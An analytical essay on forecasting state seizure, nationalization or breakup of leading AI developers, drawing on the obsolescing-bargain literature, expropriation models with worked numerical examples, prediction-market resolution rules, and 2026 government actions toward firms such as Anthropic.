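# Forecasting State Seizure or Breakup of Leading AI Developers

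## What counts as seizure or breakup, and what a forecast has to specify

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the leading ones are American and privately owned. Governments have sometimes taken over private firms that held something the state considered critical, or split up firms that had grown too dominant. Expropriation is the general term for a government taking private property, or control of it, with or without payment. Nationalization is the transfer of a private firm, or of operational control over it, to the state. A breakup is a court order, statute or settlement that splits a firm or forces it to sell a major business. Forecasters give very different estimates of how likely these outcomes are for the leading AI developers, partly because they are not all answering the same question.

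People who plan AI safety policy need this forecast because which work is useful depends on who will be in charge of AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four possible futures and lists research questions for each. If companies go on developing AI with little government intervention, the questions include how much officials can see of private development and how firms can protect their models from theft. If the US government races to build advanced AI itself, researchers need to work out how it would absorb rival projects, what safety plan it would follow and how its leaders would notice that their strategy had become too dangerous. The other two futures are an international halt and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Someone who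 spends years improving companies' voluntary testing commitments is in effect assuming that the first future will happen.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the same point about implicit bets in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, its report on a 2025 forecasting workshop. IAPS also worries about overconfidence, because loud claims that a US government project is coming could lead other countries to start their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. A planner also needs to know what would raise or lower the probability.

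### The developers and what they hold

A leading AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest cases, and most lists add Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the cost of training to confine frontier work to five or ten of the world's biggest companies and their partners. A government that moved against a leading developer would want some mix of four assets: its model weights, computing capacity, staff and methods. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips. Computing capacity means those chips and the data centres that house them. Staff can resign. Barnett and Scher list the methods as "algorithmic secrets" that need their own protection.

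A state could take some of a developer's assets and leave the rest. IAPS counts a project as nationalized if it begins in a private lab and finishes in a government one, whether the government absorbs the whole company, only the project team and its resources, or only the weights of the unfinished model. These cases affect the company very differently. A government with a copy of the weights and none of the staff could run the model but might struggle to improve it, while the company could keep operating with its own copy.

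### Forms of control, from weak to strong

The mildest form is a binding order about a product's use or release. The owners keep the firm and its managers run it, but the government decides who may buy the product or when it may go on sale. In 2022, the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A minority equity stake goes further by making the government a part owner. In August 2025, the United States took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. Under temporary operational control, officials direct the business while the owners keep their title to it. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to run most of the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, but the Supreme Court stopped him within two months. A transfer of ownership removes the shareholders altogether, as happened when Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern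 Rock in 2008.

A forced merger into a state project is stronger still, because the firm stops existing as a separate competitor. No leading AI developer has gone through one. Belfield sketches a gentler version, a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies that starts with a pilot and absorbs the remaining projects later. The coercive version might not need a merger order. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president give defense orders priority and direct some industrial production. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use it to reserve the necessary computing power for a government project, which would shut down private training runs at the frontier without nationalizing any company. Whether the law allows this without help from Congress or the courts is disputed.

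Breakup does not fit well on this scale. When AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under an antitrust settlement, its owners no longer had a single integrated firm, but the government had not taken it over. A forecaster who adds the chance of a breakup to the chance of nationalization, then subtracts any overlap, gets the chance that at least one of them happens, not the chance of state control.

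The rest of the ordering is rough too, because the scale tracks how much the state takes from the owners, which is an imperfect guide to how much it can make the firm do. For example, an order that blocks the release of a new model may constrain a developer far more than a 10% state shareholding with no board seat.

### Why ownership and control come apart

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2024, called this gap "soft nationalization". They used the term for a process in which the US government gradually gains control over AI developers through a series of policy levers, without necessarily taking ownership. They listed thirteen groups of levers, including oversight of management, limits on training and deployment, vetting of customers, security clearances for staff, control over what researchers may publish, and shareholdings. They argued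 that the government would combine levers until its security concerns were met, and would turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

They reason that the government wants control over AI where it bears on cyberattacks, weapons development and keeping the technology from China, and cares much less about the business of selling chatbots and office software. Ownership would add little to the powers the government could get by other means, and it would bring a legal and political fight. A takeover would also be hard to carry out at a company like Google, which has built its wider business around its AI models.

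I find this persuasive for a government that is moderately worried.

If officials came to believe that a developer's next model could decide a war, cost and free-market principle would count for less as reasons against nationalization. Government orders covering training, staff, customers and release would then differ from nationalization mainly in who owned the shares. Cheng and Katzke expected the line between regulation and nationalization to blur, but they gave no probabilities.

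A government can also own an institution without running it. The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private partner operates it. IAPS avoided the problem by asking about decisions instead of shares. It counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop developing the model and acquires the finished model to deploy as it sees fit. A project would not qualify if the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company kept the model. Nor would it qualify if a law made the company hand over a copy of any militarily important model after training it without government involvement. A project that combined both arrangements could qualify even if all the company's shares were privately owned.

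### Base rates and hazard rates

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to supply a starting probability. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class, per case or per firm per year. The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not already happened.

In an invented example, fifty firms in a strategic industry spend a combined 1,000 years in private hands, and governments seize ten of them. The base rate is 20% per firm, or 1% per firm per year. If an AI developer faces that 1% hazard every year, its chance of seizure within five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If a war raises the hazard to 10% in one of those years, the chance becomes 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or about 13.5%, and most of it comes from the war year. An event or condition that raises the hazard this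 sharply is a trigger.

The choice of reference class can affect a forecast more than the arithmetic does. IAPS gave its forecasters 35 past American innovations, sorted into five classes, with the share in each class that came from government-led projects. The share was 23% for earlier AI systems, 40% for technologies that spread through the whole economy, 57% for those with both beneficial and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific projects, and 78% for projects costing more than 0.1% of national income. Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five classes. None of these figures is a base rate for seizure, because a company that willingly signed a government contract could count as part of a government-led project.

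### What a forecast has to name

A probability that "the government nationalizes an AI company" has no definite meaning until the forecaster names the act, the actor, the firm, the period and the rule for deciding whether it happened. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, resolves yes if the federal government assumes "ownership or control" of a major AI lab, but it sets no threshold for either. Two traders who both expect a year-long ban on new releases could reasonably bet on opposite sides, because one might count the ban as control and the other only as regulation.

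Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* has much stricter criteria. The government must manage the company directly or gain the power to override its board and executives on core decisions, and ordinary regulation does not count. A court-ordered receivership qualifies if it puts federal officials in control, so the president need not be the one who acts.

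A forecast has to specify the firm just as carefully. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so a government that wanted shares in the lab would probably have to take them in the parent company. DeepMind is based in London, so the British government could also have a role, which a question about Washington leaves out. The chance for one named developer is also lower than the chance for at least one of several. In the invented example, five firms with independent 1% yearly hazards would have a 22% chance of at least one seizure in five years. The risks are not independent, because a wartime order would probably hit several firms at once, which lowers the figure.

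Deadlines vary too. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) runs to the end of 2028, while IAPS asked about a system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A 20% chance over three years works out to about 7% a year, compared with about 2% a year if the period is ten years.

An equity transfer shows how much depends on the definition. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving US sovereign funds 5% of each leading developer. Suppose OpenAI alone transfers 5% of its equity to a fund that the federal government wholly owns, with no board seat, veto or other conditions.

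Several betting sites have rules that bear on this case. Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* reproduces the definition of a stake from Polymarket, an exchange for bets on events. Kalshi, a rival exchange, has a standard contract, *COMPANYSTAKE*, with a blank for the percentage, and a separate question about "operational control" whose rule PredictMarketCap repeats. Manifold has two questions, *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* and *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*. The second separates "hard" from "soft" nationalization. Deadlines aside, the results are as follows.

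| Definition | Does the 5% stake count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, any stake | Yes | Shares in a wholly government-owned fund qualify |
| Kalshi, "at least 5%" | Yes | The stake meets the threshold |
| Kalshi, "at least 10%" | No | Even 9.9% would fall short |
| Manifold, 5% or more | Unclear | The question's author would not count the government as an investor in a fund that owns the shares |
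| Manifold, soft nationalization | No | Ownership matters only above 25% of votes, and a second kind of control must accompany it |
| Manifold, hard nationalization | No | The government needs a majority or comprehensive control |
| Kalshi, operational control | No | A passive shareholder does not run the company |
| IAPS, government-led project | No | The government neither directs training nor acquires the model |

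Timing can change how a question resolves even in clear cases. Kalshi's stake contract requires only a public announcement, and a later sale of the shares does not reverse the result. Polymarket's question on OpenAI, which Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* reproduces, requires a completed or binding acquisition. If the government announced a stake in December but signed no binding agreement until March, the Kalshi contract could pay out when the Polymarket one did not.

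Manifold's rule for soft nationalization requires government control over two of management, operations and finances. A federal licence for large training runs counts as control over operations, and mandatory profit-sharing with the government counts as control over finances. Congress could therefore meet the rule by passing those two laws without taking any shares, yet a 5% government stake in every developer would not be enough. Belfield, by contrast, treats advance approval of training runs as a possible later step in ordinary regulation.

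## The obsolescing bargain: why governments rewrite terms after investment is made

A forecaster needs to know why governments have seized firms to judge whether an AI developer belongs in the same reference class. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, gave the best-known answer in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He argued that an investor's bargaining power is greatest before it spends its money. Once the money is in assets the investor cannot move, that power declines, and the host government rewrites the terms that attracted the investment. This is usually called the obsolescing bargain. Vernon was writing about American multinationals abroad, and *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) places his original argument in the natural resource industries.

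### From good terms to seizure

Suppose a government suspects there is copper under a mountain but lacks the money and engineers to mine it. A foreign company has both, and could explore elsewhere. So the government offers generous terms, perhaps low taxes for twenty years. The company accepts, finds copper and builds a mine.

The company can no longer threaten to go elsewhere, because its shafts and smelter are sunk assets, which would lose most of their value to the owner if it moved or withdrew them. Meanwhile, local engineers learn the business, and local firms appear that could take over the work. Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how officials then start to doubt that the company is worth what it costs the country, especially if profits are far larger than expected and flow back to the parent company. The government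 may raise taxes, demand part ownership or take the whole mine.

Success also makes the project look less risky. *Minerals, Multinationals, and Foreign investment in Latin America* (1977), a review article, quotes Vernon's remark that perceived risk "drops precipitately" when exploration succeeds, so that the company's returns "no longer seem appropriate to the risk". If a company explores ten sites for $10 million each and finds copper at only one, it has to recover $100 million from that mine, but the government sees a mine that cost $10 million to find. A government that still needs exploration is in a weaker position. By 1977, 29 oil companies had spent $531 million drilling about seventy wells in the Peruvian jungle with few successes, and there was talk of offering them new inducements to try again.

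Chile's copper industry went through nearly every stage of the process Vernon described. Edwards (2025), in *Expropriation Without Compensation*, traces its history from 1955, when Chile replaced a flat 65% tax on profits with a sliding rate. The rate started at 75% and fell to 50% for a mine that doubled its output. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran the big mines, and their production rose steadily. The copper price then climbed from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969. The government bought 51% of the largest mines in two rounds, in 1967 and 1969. In the second round, it also secured 91% of any gain from prices above 60 cents.

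In 1971, under the socialist president Salvador Allende, Chile nationalized the rest. Officials took the book value of the mines, deducted all profits above 12% a year since 1955, and concluded that the two companies owed Chile almost $400 million. The companies had expanded under the 1955 terms, and the government now penalized them for profits made under those terms.

Ideology explains some of this. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) lists Chile among the seizures that followed a change of regime and had mainly political causes. But Congress passed the amendment unanimously, and the conservatives who voted for it had insisted that it exempt smaller mines and factories. I doubt that a Marxist president could have won their votes with only Marxist arguments for taking the mines.

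### What the formal models assume and prove

Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations from Perfect Capital Mobility*, turned the idea into a model of a small country that imports both capital and managers. The government can seize machinery and buildings. It cannot seize the managers, who leave with their technical knowledge and their contacts abroad, and no other foreigners will replace them. The government seizes the investment if

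F(K, H, L) − P > Y

Here F is the country's output after a seizure, which depends on all the capital in the country (K), its own managers (H) and its workers (L). P is any penalty for the seizure, and Y is national income if the government leaves the investors alone.

Investors know that each additional machine makes seizure more tempting. They stop investing just before the government would seize their capital, even though another machine would earn more than the world interest rate. The country ends up with too little capital, and the government never seizes anything. Eaton and Gersovitz conclude that the threat can distort investment badly even if seizures are rare.

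In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, if many investors compete, a harsher penalty for seizure makes the host country richer because investors trust it with more capital. If there is a single monopolist investor, a harsher penalty makes the country poorer. Training more local managers, as in Vernon's learning stage, makes seizure more attractive. Investors foresee this and invest less, which may also lower national income. But if investors choose a technology that makes seizure less attractive, investment can end up higher than it would have been without the threat. To produce actual seizures in the model, Eaton and Gersovitz had to assume that investors commit their money before they know how many capable managers the country will have.

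Eaton and Gersovitz modelled a single round of investment. Thomas and Worrall, in the working paper behind their 1994 article, let the relationship run indefinitely. Each year the company invests, the plant produces, and the government decides how much of the output to keep. No court can stop the government from keeping everything, but if it does, the company never invests there again, and the government cannot run the plant alone. The relationship cannot have a known final year, because the government would take everything in that year and the company would refuse to invest.

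A contract that no court can enforce lasts only if both sides always prefer keeping it to breaking it. Economists call such a contract self-enforcing. For a government that is indifferent to risk, the condition is

t + αV ≥ r

where t is the company's payment to the government this year, r is the whole of this year's output, and V is the value, as of next year, of everything the contract still promises the government. The discount factor α converts next year's money into today's. The company must also expect to gain from continuing.

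Thomas and Worrall prove that under the contract most profitable for the company, the government gets nothing until investment is about to reach its highest level. The promise of later payments keeps the government from seizing the output. As those payments come closer, the company can safely invest more. Investment therefore starts below the efficient level and never falls. If the government is patient enough, investment eventually becomes efficient. Otherwise it settles at a lower level, and by then the government is taking all the expected profit.

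In one of their examples, a plant produces nothing in half of all years and 4√I in the others, where I is the amount invested, so the efficient investment is 1 and a good year yields 4. Suppose the government values next year's income at two-thirds of this year's. Solving their equations for that case shows that the company must hand over 2 in every good year to prevent a seizure, which leaves it with an expected profit of zero. If the government is any less patient, no contract can sustain efficient investment.

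In Thomas and Worrall's model, the government's share rises over time, as Vernon said it would. They explain the rise as something the company planned from the start, whereas Vernon explains it as the government reopening a deal that has become unfavourable to it. A tax rise in a mine's fifteenth year could fit either explanation. The basic version of their model assumes that capital wears out within a year, so the result does not depend on a long-lived asset such as a mine.

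### The seizure decision in numbers

The figures in this illustration are invented, and the model is simpler than either of the published ones. A firm earns 100 a year from a mine and pays 20 of it to the state. The state discounts the future at 0.9, so a payment due next year is worth 90% of the same payment today. If the state leaves the firm alone for good, it receives

20 + (20 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.9²) + … = 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200

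If the state seizes the mine, it runs the business at half the firm's efficiency and earns 50 in the first year. Income then falls by 5% a year as equipment wears out and skilled staff leave. Seizure is worth 50/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 345, less any compensation the state pays and penalties it suffers, such as lost loans or cancelled investment. The state gains by seizing unless compensation and penalties together exceed about 145.

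The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Change to the example | Value of cooperation | Value of seizure | Compensation and penalties needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 345 | 145 |
| State runs the mine at a quarter of the firm's efficiency | 200 | 172 | 0 |
| Income decays by 20% a year after seizure | 200 | 179 | 0 |
| Firm pays the state 30 a year | 300 | 345 | 45 |
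| Mine's earnings double for good, payment stays at 20 | 200 | 690 | 490 |

A state that can run the mine at only 25% of the firm's efficiency has no reason to seize it. Seizure becomes worthwhile at about 29%, which the state can reach as local engineers learn the business, even if nothing else changes. A permanent rise in the copper price has a larger effect if the firm's payment is fixed. Chile's claim to 91% of the gains from high prices addressed that problem without a full takeover.

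Compensation matters more than anything in the table. The firm keeps 80 a year, which is worth 800 at the same discount rate. A state that paid the firm 800 for a mine it could run only half as well would lose heavily. Even without other penalties, seizure is profitable here only if the state pays less than about 18% of what the mine is worth to its owner. Chile's officials put the book value of Kennecott's mine, El Teniente, at $319 million before deducting past profits. Edwards estimates from expected cash flow that the mine was worth about $666 million, assuming a 10% cost of capital.

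Seizure is also wasteful, which gives both sides a reason to avoid it. If the firm raised its payment from 20 to a little over 34.5 a year, the state would do better by accepting than by seizing the mine without compensation. The firm would still keep about 65 a year instead of losing everything. On these figures, one would expect many rewritten contracts and few takeovers. A takeover requires some further reason, such as the government distrusting the firm's new offer or wanting the mine for something other than income. A military use for the asset, for example, would make seizure more valuable to the state, but this calculation leaves it out.

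### Why factories are harder to squeeze than mines

Most of the early support for Vernon came from mining and oil. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) looked for the same pattern among 563 manufacturing subsidiaries of American firms in 49 developing countries. He measured the outcome of each bargain by the parent company's ownership share. The relative power of company and government helped explain the outcomes, but he found no built-in tendency for power to pass to governments like the one in natural resources. Power might shift to governments if the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a global production network. Where technology kept changing, the bargain obsolesced very slowly, and companies could even become stronger.

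The mine example suggests why. If the government runs the mine half as efficiently as the firm did, seizure stops being profitable when income afterwards falls by more than about 17% a year. Copper ore does not become obsolete that fast, but a factory cut off from its parent company's new designs might.

Eden, Lenway and Schuler describe other studies that count against Vernon's theory. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they arrived, when they wanted access to its market. Their bargaining position improved once they had ties to local suppliers and other businesses. A study of foreign subsidiaries in India from 1973 to 1985 found that companies with advanced technology or larger investments were better at defending their terms over the long run. Vernon's theory implies the opposite about larger investments, since a company with more to lose should be easier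 to pressure.

Thomas and Worrall replied to Kobrin that their model is of manufacturing and the government's share still rises in it, so any forces working the other way would have to be especially strong. This is a weak answer to Kobrin's empirical finding, because those forces may be that strong.

Kobrin's measure is easier to criticize because a government can take most of a company's income without changing its shareholding. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, and a dataset of ownership shares would not show the change. Kobrin himself pointed out that the meaning of a 60% stake depends on whether the company wanted all the shares or two-thirds of them. His results are better evidence of who owned the factories than of how the income was divided.

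Defenders can also point to Vernon's view, noted by Kobrin, that companies recovered their early advantages when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew. Oil companies regained some power when production moved into deep, difficult waters. On this reading, factories and mines follow the same rule and differ in how long the government keeps needing something new from the company. I think this is the most useful version of the theory, though it means giving up the claim that every bargain decays with time.

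### When the absence of seizures is weak evidence

Companies that expect a government to rewrite their terms take precautions. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies built plants in stages, even though this was less efficient, so that they would have something left to offer when officials pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake oil project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. When it resumed the project, it split the investment into six stages. One executive said, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there".

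Alliances can help too, although the evidence from Chile is mixed. Eden and colleagues report that the political scientist Theodore Moran found that Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no such allies in Chile, got none. Edwards writes that neither company received anything from the Allende government. Insurance may account for some of the difference, since a US government agency had insured about $85 million that Chile owed Kennecott.

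These precautions make historical rates harder to use. Governments may have seized few factories because factories are poor targets, or because owners had taken steps to ensure that seizure would not be worthwhile. If the owners' precautions explain the low rate, it understates the risk to a company that has taken none. The same argument can make the theory very hard to refute, since a defender could count both a seizure and the absence of one as support. It would be better to test whether companies stage their investments, or whether taxes rise after the money is sunk.

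Electricity is a promising industry in which to look for the obsolescing bargain, because a power station cannot move and its owner depends on the government for prices and permits. Ramamurti and Doh (2004), in *Rethinking foreign infrastructure investment in developing countries*, argue that regulation exposes infrastructure to the bargain in a way that manufacturing escapes. Stanford PESD's *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* records that private investment in power generation in developing countries surged during the 1990s and then fell steeply. The fall fits Vernon's theory but could have had other causes. Individual cases are stronger evidence. Wellhausen (2012), in *When Governments Break Contracts*, describes how the Indian state of Maharashtra cancelled the American company Enron's $2.8 billion power station in 1995, when investment was well under way. She also describes a manufacturing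 case, in which Uzbekistan nationalized the Korean company Daewoo's share of a textile business after it had become a leader in the country's cotton industry.

### Bargaining over policy instead of entry

Eden and colleagues propose to replace Vernon's theory with a broader one, the political bargaining model. They argue that governments and foreign companies now bargain repeatedly over taxes, regulation and other policies, often for a whole industry at once, and seldom over whether a company may enter. The two sides may want compatible things. Each side's power depends on how badly the other wants what it has, and on constraints such as trade agreements, campaign groups and earlier promises. In their model, the pattern Vernon described, in which the company starts strong and then weakens, is a rare special case.

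This is a more realistic picture of most dealings between companies and governments, and it fits control by regulation better than a theory about mines does, but it is less useful for forecasting. Eden and colleagues expect the outcome to favour whoever has more actual bargaining power, but so many things contribute to that power that an analyst could explain almost any result afterwards. Vernon's prediction that terms get worse once the money is sunk and the government can manage without the company could be proved wrong. A forecaster could use Vernon's prediction where it fits and the broader model to list what might prevent the predicted outcome.

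### Treaties and investors of the same nationality

Investment treaties are one such obstacle. In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors, who can often take disputes to international arbitration. A government that cancels a mining contract could now be ordered to pay a large award. Critics of Vernon can therefore argue that his theory describes a period before treaties made renegotiation expensive.

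Eden reports that Vernon thought the treaties promised little and were easy to breach. Argentina's record gives him some support. Wellhausen notes that by March 2012 Argentina was six years late in paying two American companies awards worth $300 million, though the United States suspended Argentina's trade benefits in response.

In the mine example, a treaty adds to the compensation and penalties the state must weigh against its gain of 145, but it doesn't reduce that gain. In *Contracting with Whom?*, Bauerle Danzman (2016) argues from data on 114 developing countries that treaties do most to attract investment where the obsolescing bargain is most protracted, in industries that rely on strong contracts with the state. If she is right, treaties attract investment because investors still face the risk Vernon described.

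Thomas and Worrall's model has only one investor, so a government that seizes its output loses all future investment. Wellhausen argues in *The Shield of Nationality* that the penalty can be smaller in a real economy, where there are many investors and those from the victim's home country are the most likely to react. They tend to share the victim's political risks and can call on the same diplomats, so when a government breaks its contract with one company, they tend to conclude that they could be next. Investors of other nationalities are mostly indifferent. She supports this with statistics on foreign investment after contract breaches and with more than 130 interviews in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania.

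A government with investors from many countries can therefore mistreat one group without losing the others. Suppose a second mine, worth 200 to the state, is about to open on the same terms as the first. If its owner comes from the same country as the first mine's owner and would cancel the project in response to a seizure, the state would lose more than the 145 it stood to gain. If the owner comes from another country and would open the mine anyway, the second mine gives the state no reason to hold back from seizing the first.

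Vernon's last book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), extended his concern to rich countries. Eden reads its question "What have you done for me lately?" as one that governments there were starting to ask multinationals, including domestic ones. A company in a dispute with its own government cannot turn to a foreign embassy for help, and investment treaties generally protect only foreign investors.

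## How far the obsolescing bargain fits AI developers

Vernon's theory fits a mine because the owner cannot move it and the government can learn to run it. An AI developer's data centers are also immovable, but its researchers can resign and join a rival, and a leading model may be unremarkable a year later. A government considering seizure would need to estimate how much of the value it seized would remain by then.

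### What a government could take, and how long it would last

Data centers and their power contracts come closest to a mine. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Much of this money goes into data centers. Land, buildings and grid connections cannot be moved, lose value slowly and would run under hired contractors. The power supply alone can be worth taking, because a new grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

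However, these buildings often belong to someone other than the developer. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, stresses how heavily OpenAI has depended on Microsoft for computing, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. A government that seized Anthropic would take over its computing contracts and the obligation to pay for them, but it would also have to move against Amazon or Google to get the machines.

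Chips are only partly a sunk cost, because their owner can ship or sell them. Brookings notes that some standard Nvidia data-center chips are portable enough to smuggle. A government that seized the chips could run them itself or give them to a company it preferred, but they lose value whenever a faster generation comes out.

Model weights are the easiest asset to take and probably the quickest to become outdated. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights can use a model on its own terms, whatever happens to the developer's policies or finances. But that copy falls behind as others release better models. On an index the research group Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks, 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

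The seven-week figure understates how long a model stays useful, because Epoch AI counts even a tiny difference in score as a change of leader. How quickly other models catch up is a better guide. In early 2026, the best models with freely downloadable weights were, by Epoch AI's estimate, four months behind the best closed ones on average. Models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If a government seized a leading model's weights, hobbyists might be able to run an equally capable model at home within a year.

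A lead is worth more in some uses than those averages suggest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test that British and American government institutes ran on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on about 20 of the flaws.

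A government could copy a lab's code, data and notes on model design, but some of its training methods exist only in people's heads. The blogger jhallard, who had spent a few years on the technical side of a leading lab, argued in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. Experiments succeed or fail for reasons that take weeks to work out, and researchers settle large questions by judgment under time pressure. Another lab might also struggle to use a seized technique that depends on the original model's design.

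Staff can leave an AI developer if the government seizes it. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many senior researchers are rich enough to resign on principle. The government has some leverage over those on work visas, but it cannot make anyone work hard. Eaton and Gersovitz's model, in which managers leave after expropriation, therefore fits an AI lab better than it fits most mines.

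A developer's users and revenue depend on its other assets. Some customers have built a model into their daily work and would take time to switch, but they can leave when their contracts end. If they left, the developer would also lose data for training its next model. After a seizure, the government could collect subscriptions for as long as the product kept up with its rivals.

### The seizure decision when income decays quickly

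In the mine example, the firm paid the state 20 a year, which made cooperation worth 200, and seizure brought in 50 in the first year and 5% less in each later year. For an AI developer, suppose that income falls by 60% a year instead, as staff leave and rivals release better models. Seizure is then worth

50/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 78

A state that wants only revenue leaves the firm alone. The 60% figure is invented, but any decay faster than about 17% a year leads to the same conclusion. If the income vanished entirely after one year, seizure would still bring in 50.

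Now suppose that seizure also gives the state something it values for security, such as exclusive use of a model for intelligence work. Call the first year's value S, and let it fade by 60% a year like the income. If the state pays no compensation and suffers no penalty, seizure pays when

(50 + S)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) > 200

which means when S is above 78. (It is a coincidence that this matches the earlier 78.) The state would have to value the security benefit at almost four times what the firm pays it each year. That is a lot for a government comparing budget lines and very little for one that fears losing a war.

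| Change to the example | Value of cooperation | Value of seizure, revenue only | First-year security value at which seizure pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 78 | 78 |
| Security value does not fade | 200 | 78 | 12 |
| Income and security value fall by 90% a year | 200 | 55 | 132 |
| AI replaces departing staff, so both fall by only 10% a year | 200 | 263 | 0 |
| Firm's payment to the state grows by 5% a year | 364 | 78 | 183 |
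| State compensates the owners with 800 | 200 | 78, before compensation | 590 |

The second row shows that much depends on whether the security benefit lasts. The benefit of having a frozen copy of a model probably fades. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, so exclusive use of one model would not keep the United States ahead of China for long. The benefit could last if the state kept the whole research effort going, but it would need the staff to do that.

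The example makes seizure look more attractive in one respect, because it starts with a profitable firm. In early 2026, jhallard described the leading labs as far from profitable and committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of computing, in some cases tens of billions. A government that seized such a lab might have to fund it before making any money from it.

### Whether coercion would cost a lab its lead

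jhallard offers a possible cause for the 60% decay in a thought experiment that begins with a real dispute. In February 2026, the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In the hypothetical continuation, the government compels Anthropic to supply an existing model, which falls behind the market within three months. The government then obtains the newest model, but that model refuses some military requests because of how Anthropic trained it, so the government forces the company to retrain it without the refusals.

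Anthropic complies, but employees stop working late, put everything in writing to protect themselves and take twice as long to do their work. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably safety researchers first. Investors notice that the state can requisition what they paid for, and the company struggles to raise money for computing it has already ordered. The government guarantees those orders in return for board seats and more classified work, and security clearances then divide the staff. Customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer a leader.

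Each step is plausible, but later events fit the story badly. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as one of the largest venture capital rounds in history at the time. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161 on Epoch AI's index, compared with about 159 for OpenAI's best model from April. These events test only the first stage of the imagined sequence, since a public fight over contract terms is much milder than a forced retraining. But they suggest that investors will tolerate more political risk than jhallard expected.

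jhallard also cites Meta as evidence that hiring alone does not produce a lead, since it hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on packages worth tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up by early 2026. That example is weaker now, because Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on the index in April 2026, when the best released model had about 158, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so Meta was roughly ten weeks behind. A government could hardly pay such salaries itself, but it could hire a contractor that pays them.

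A more basic reply to jhallard is that a government may not need the company to stay ahead. It may want to keep a technology from others, or to decide how people use it, and accept slower progress as a result. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The government could impose these restrictions without having its own engineers or relying on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's.

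But the same episode weakens the case for seizure. The government cut off foreign access with a letter, without taking any shares, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. The security value in the inequality should therefore include only what a takeover would add beyond what the government can already get by order or contract. That could be well below 78 even for a government that cares a great deal about AI. The thought experiment is thus a better argument against running a lab by force than against controlling its sales.

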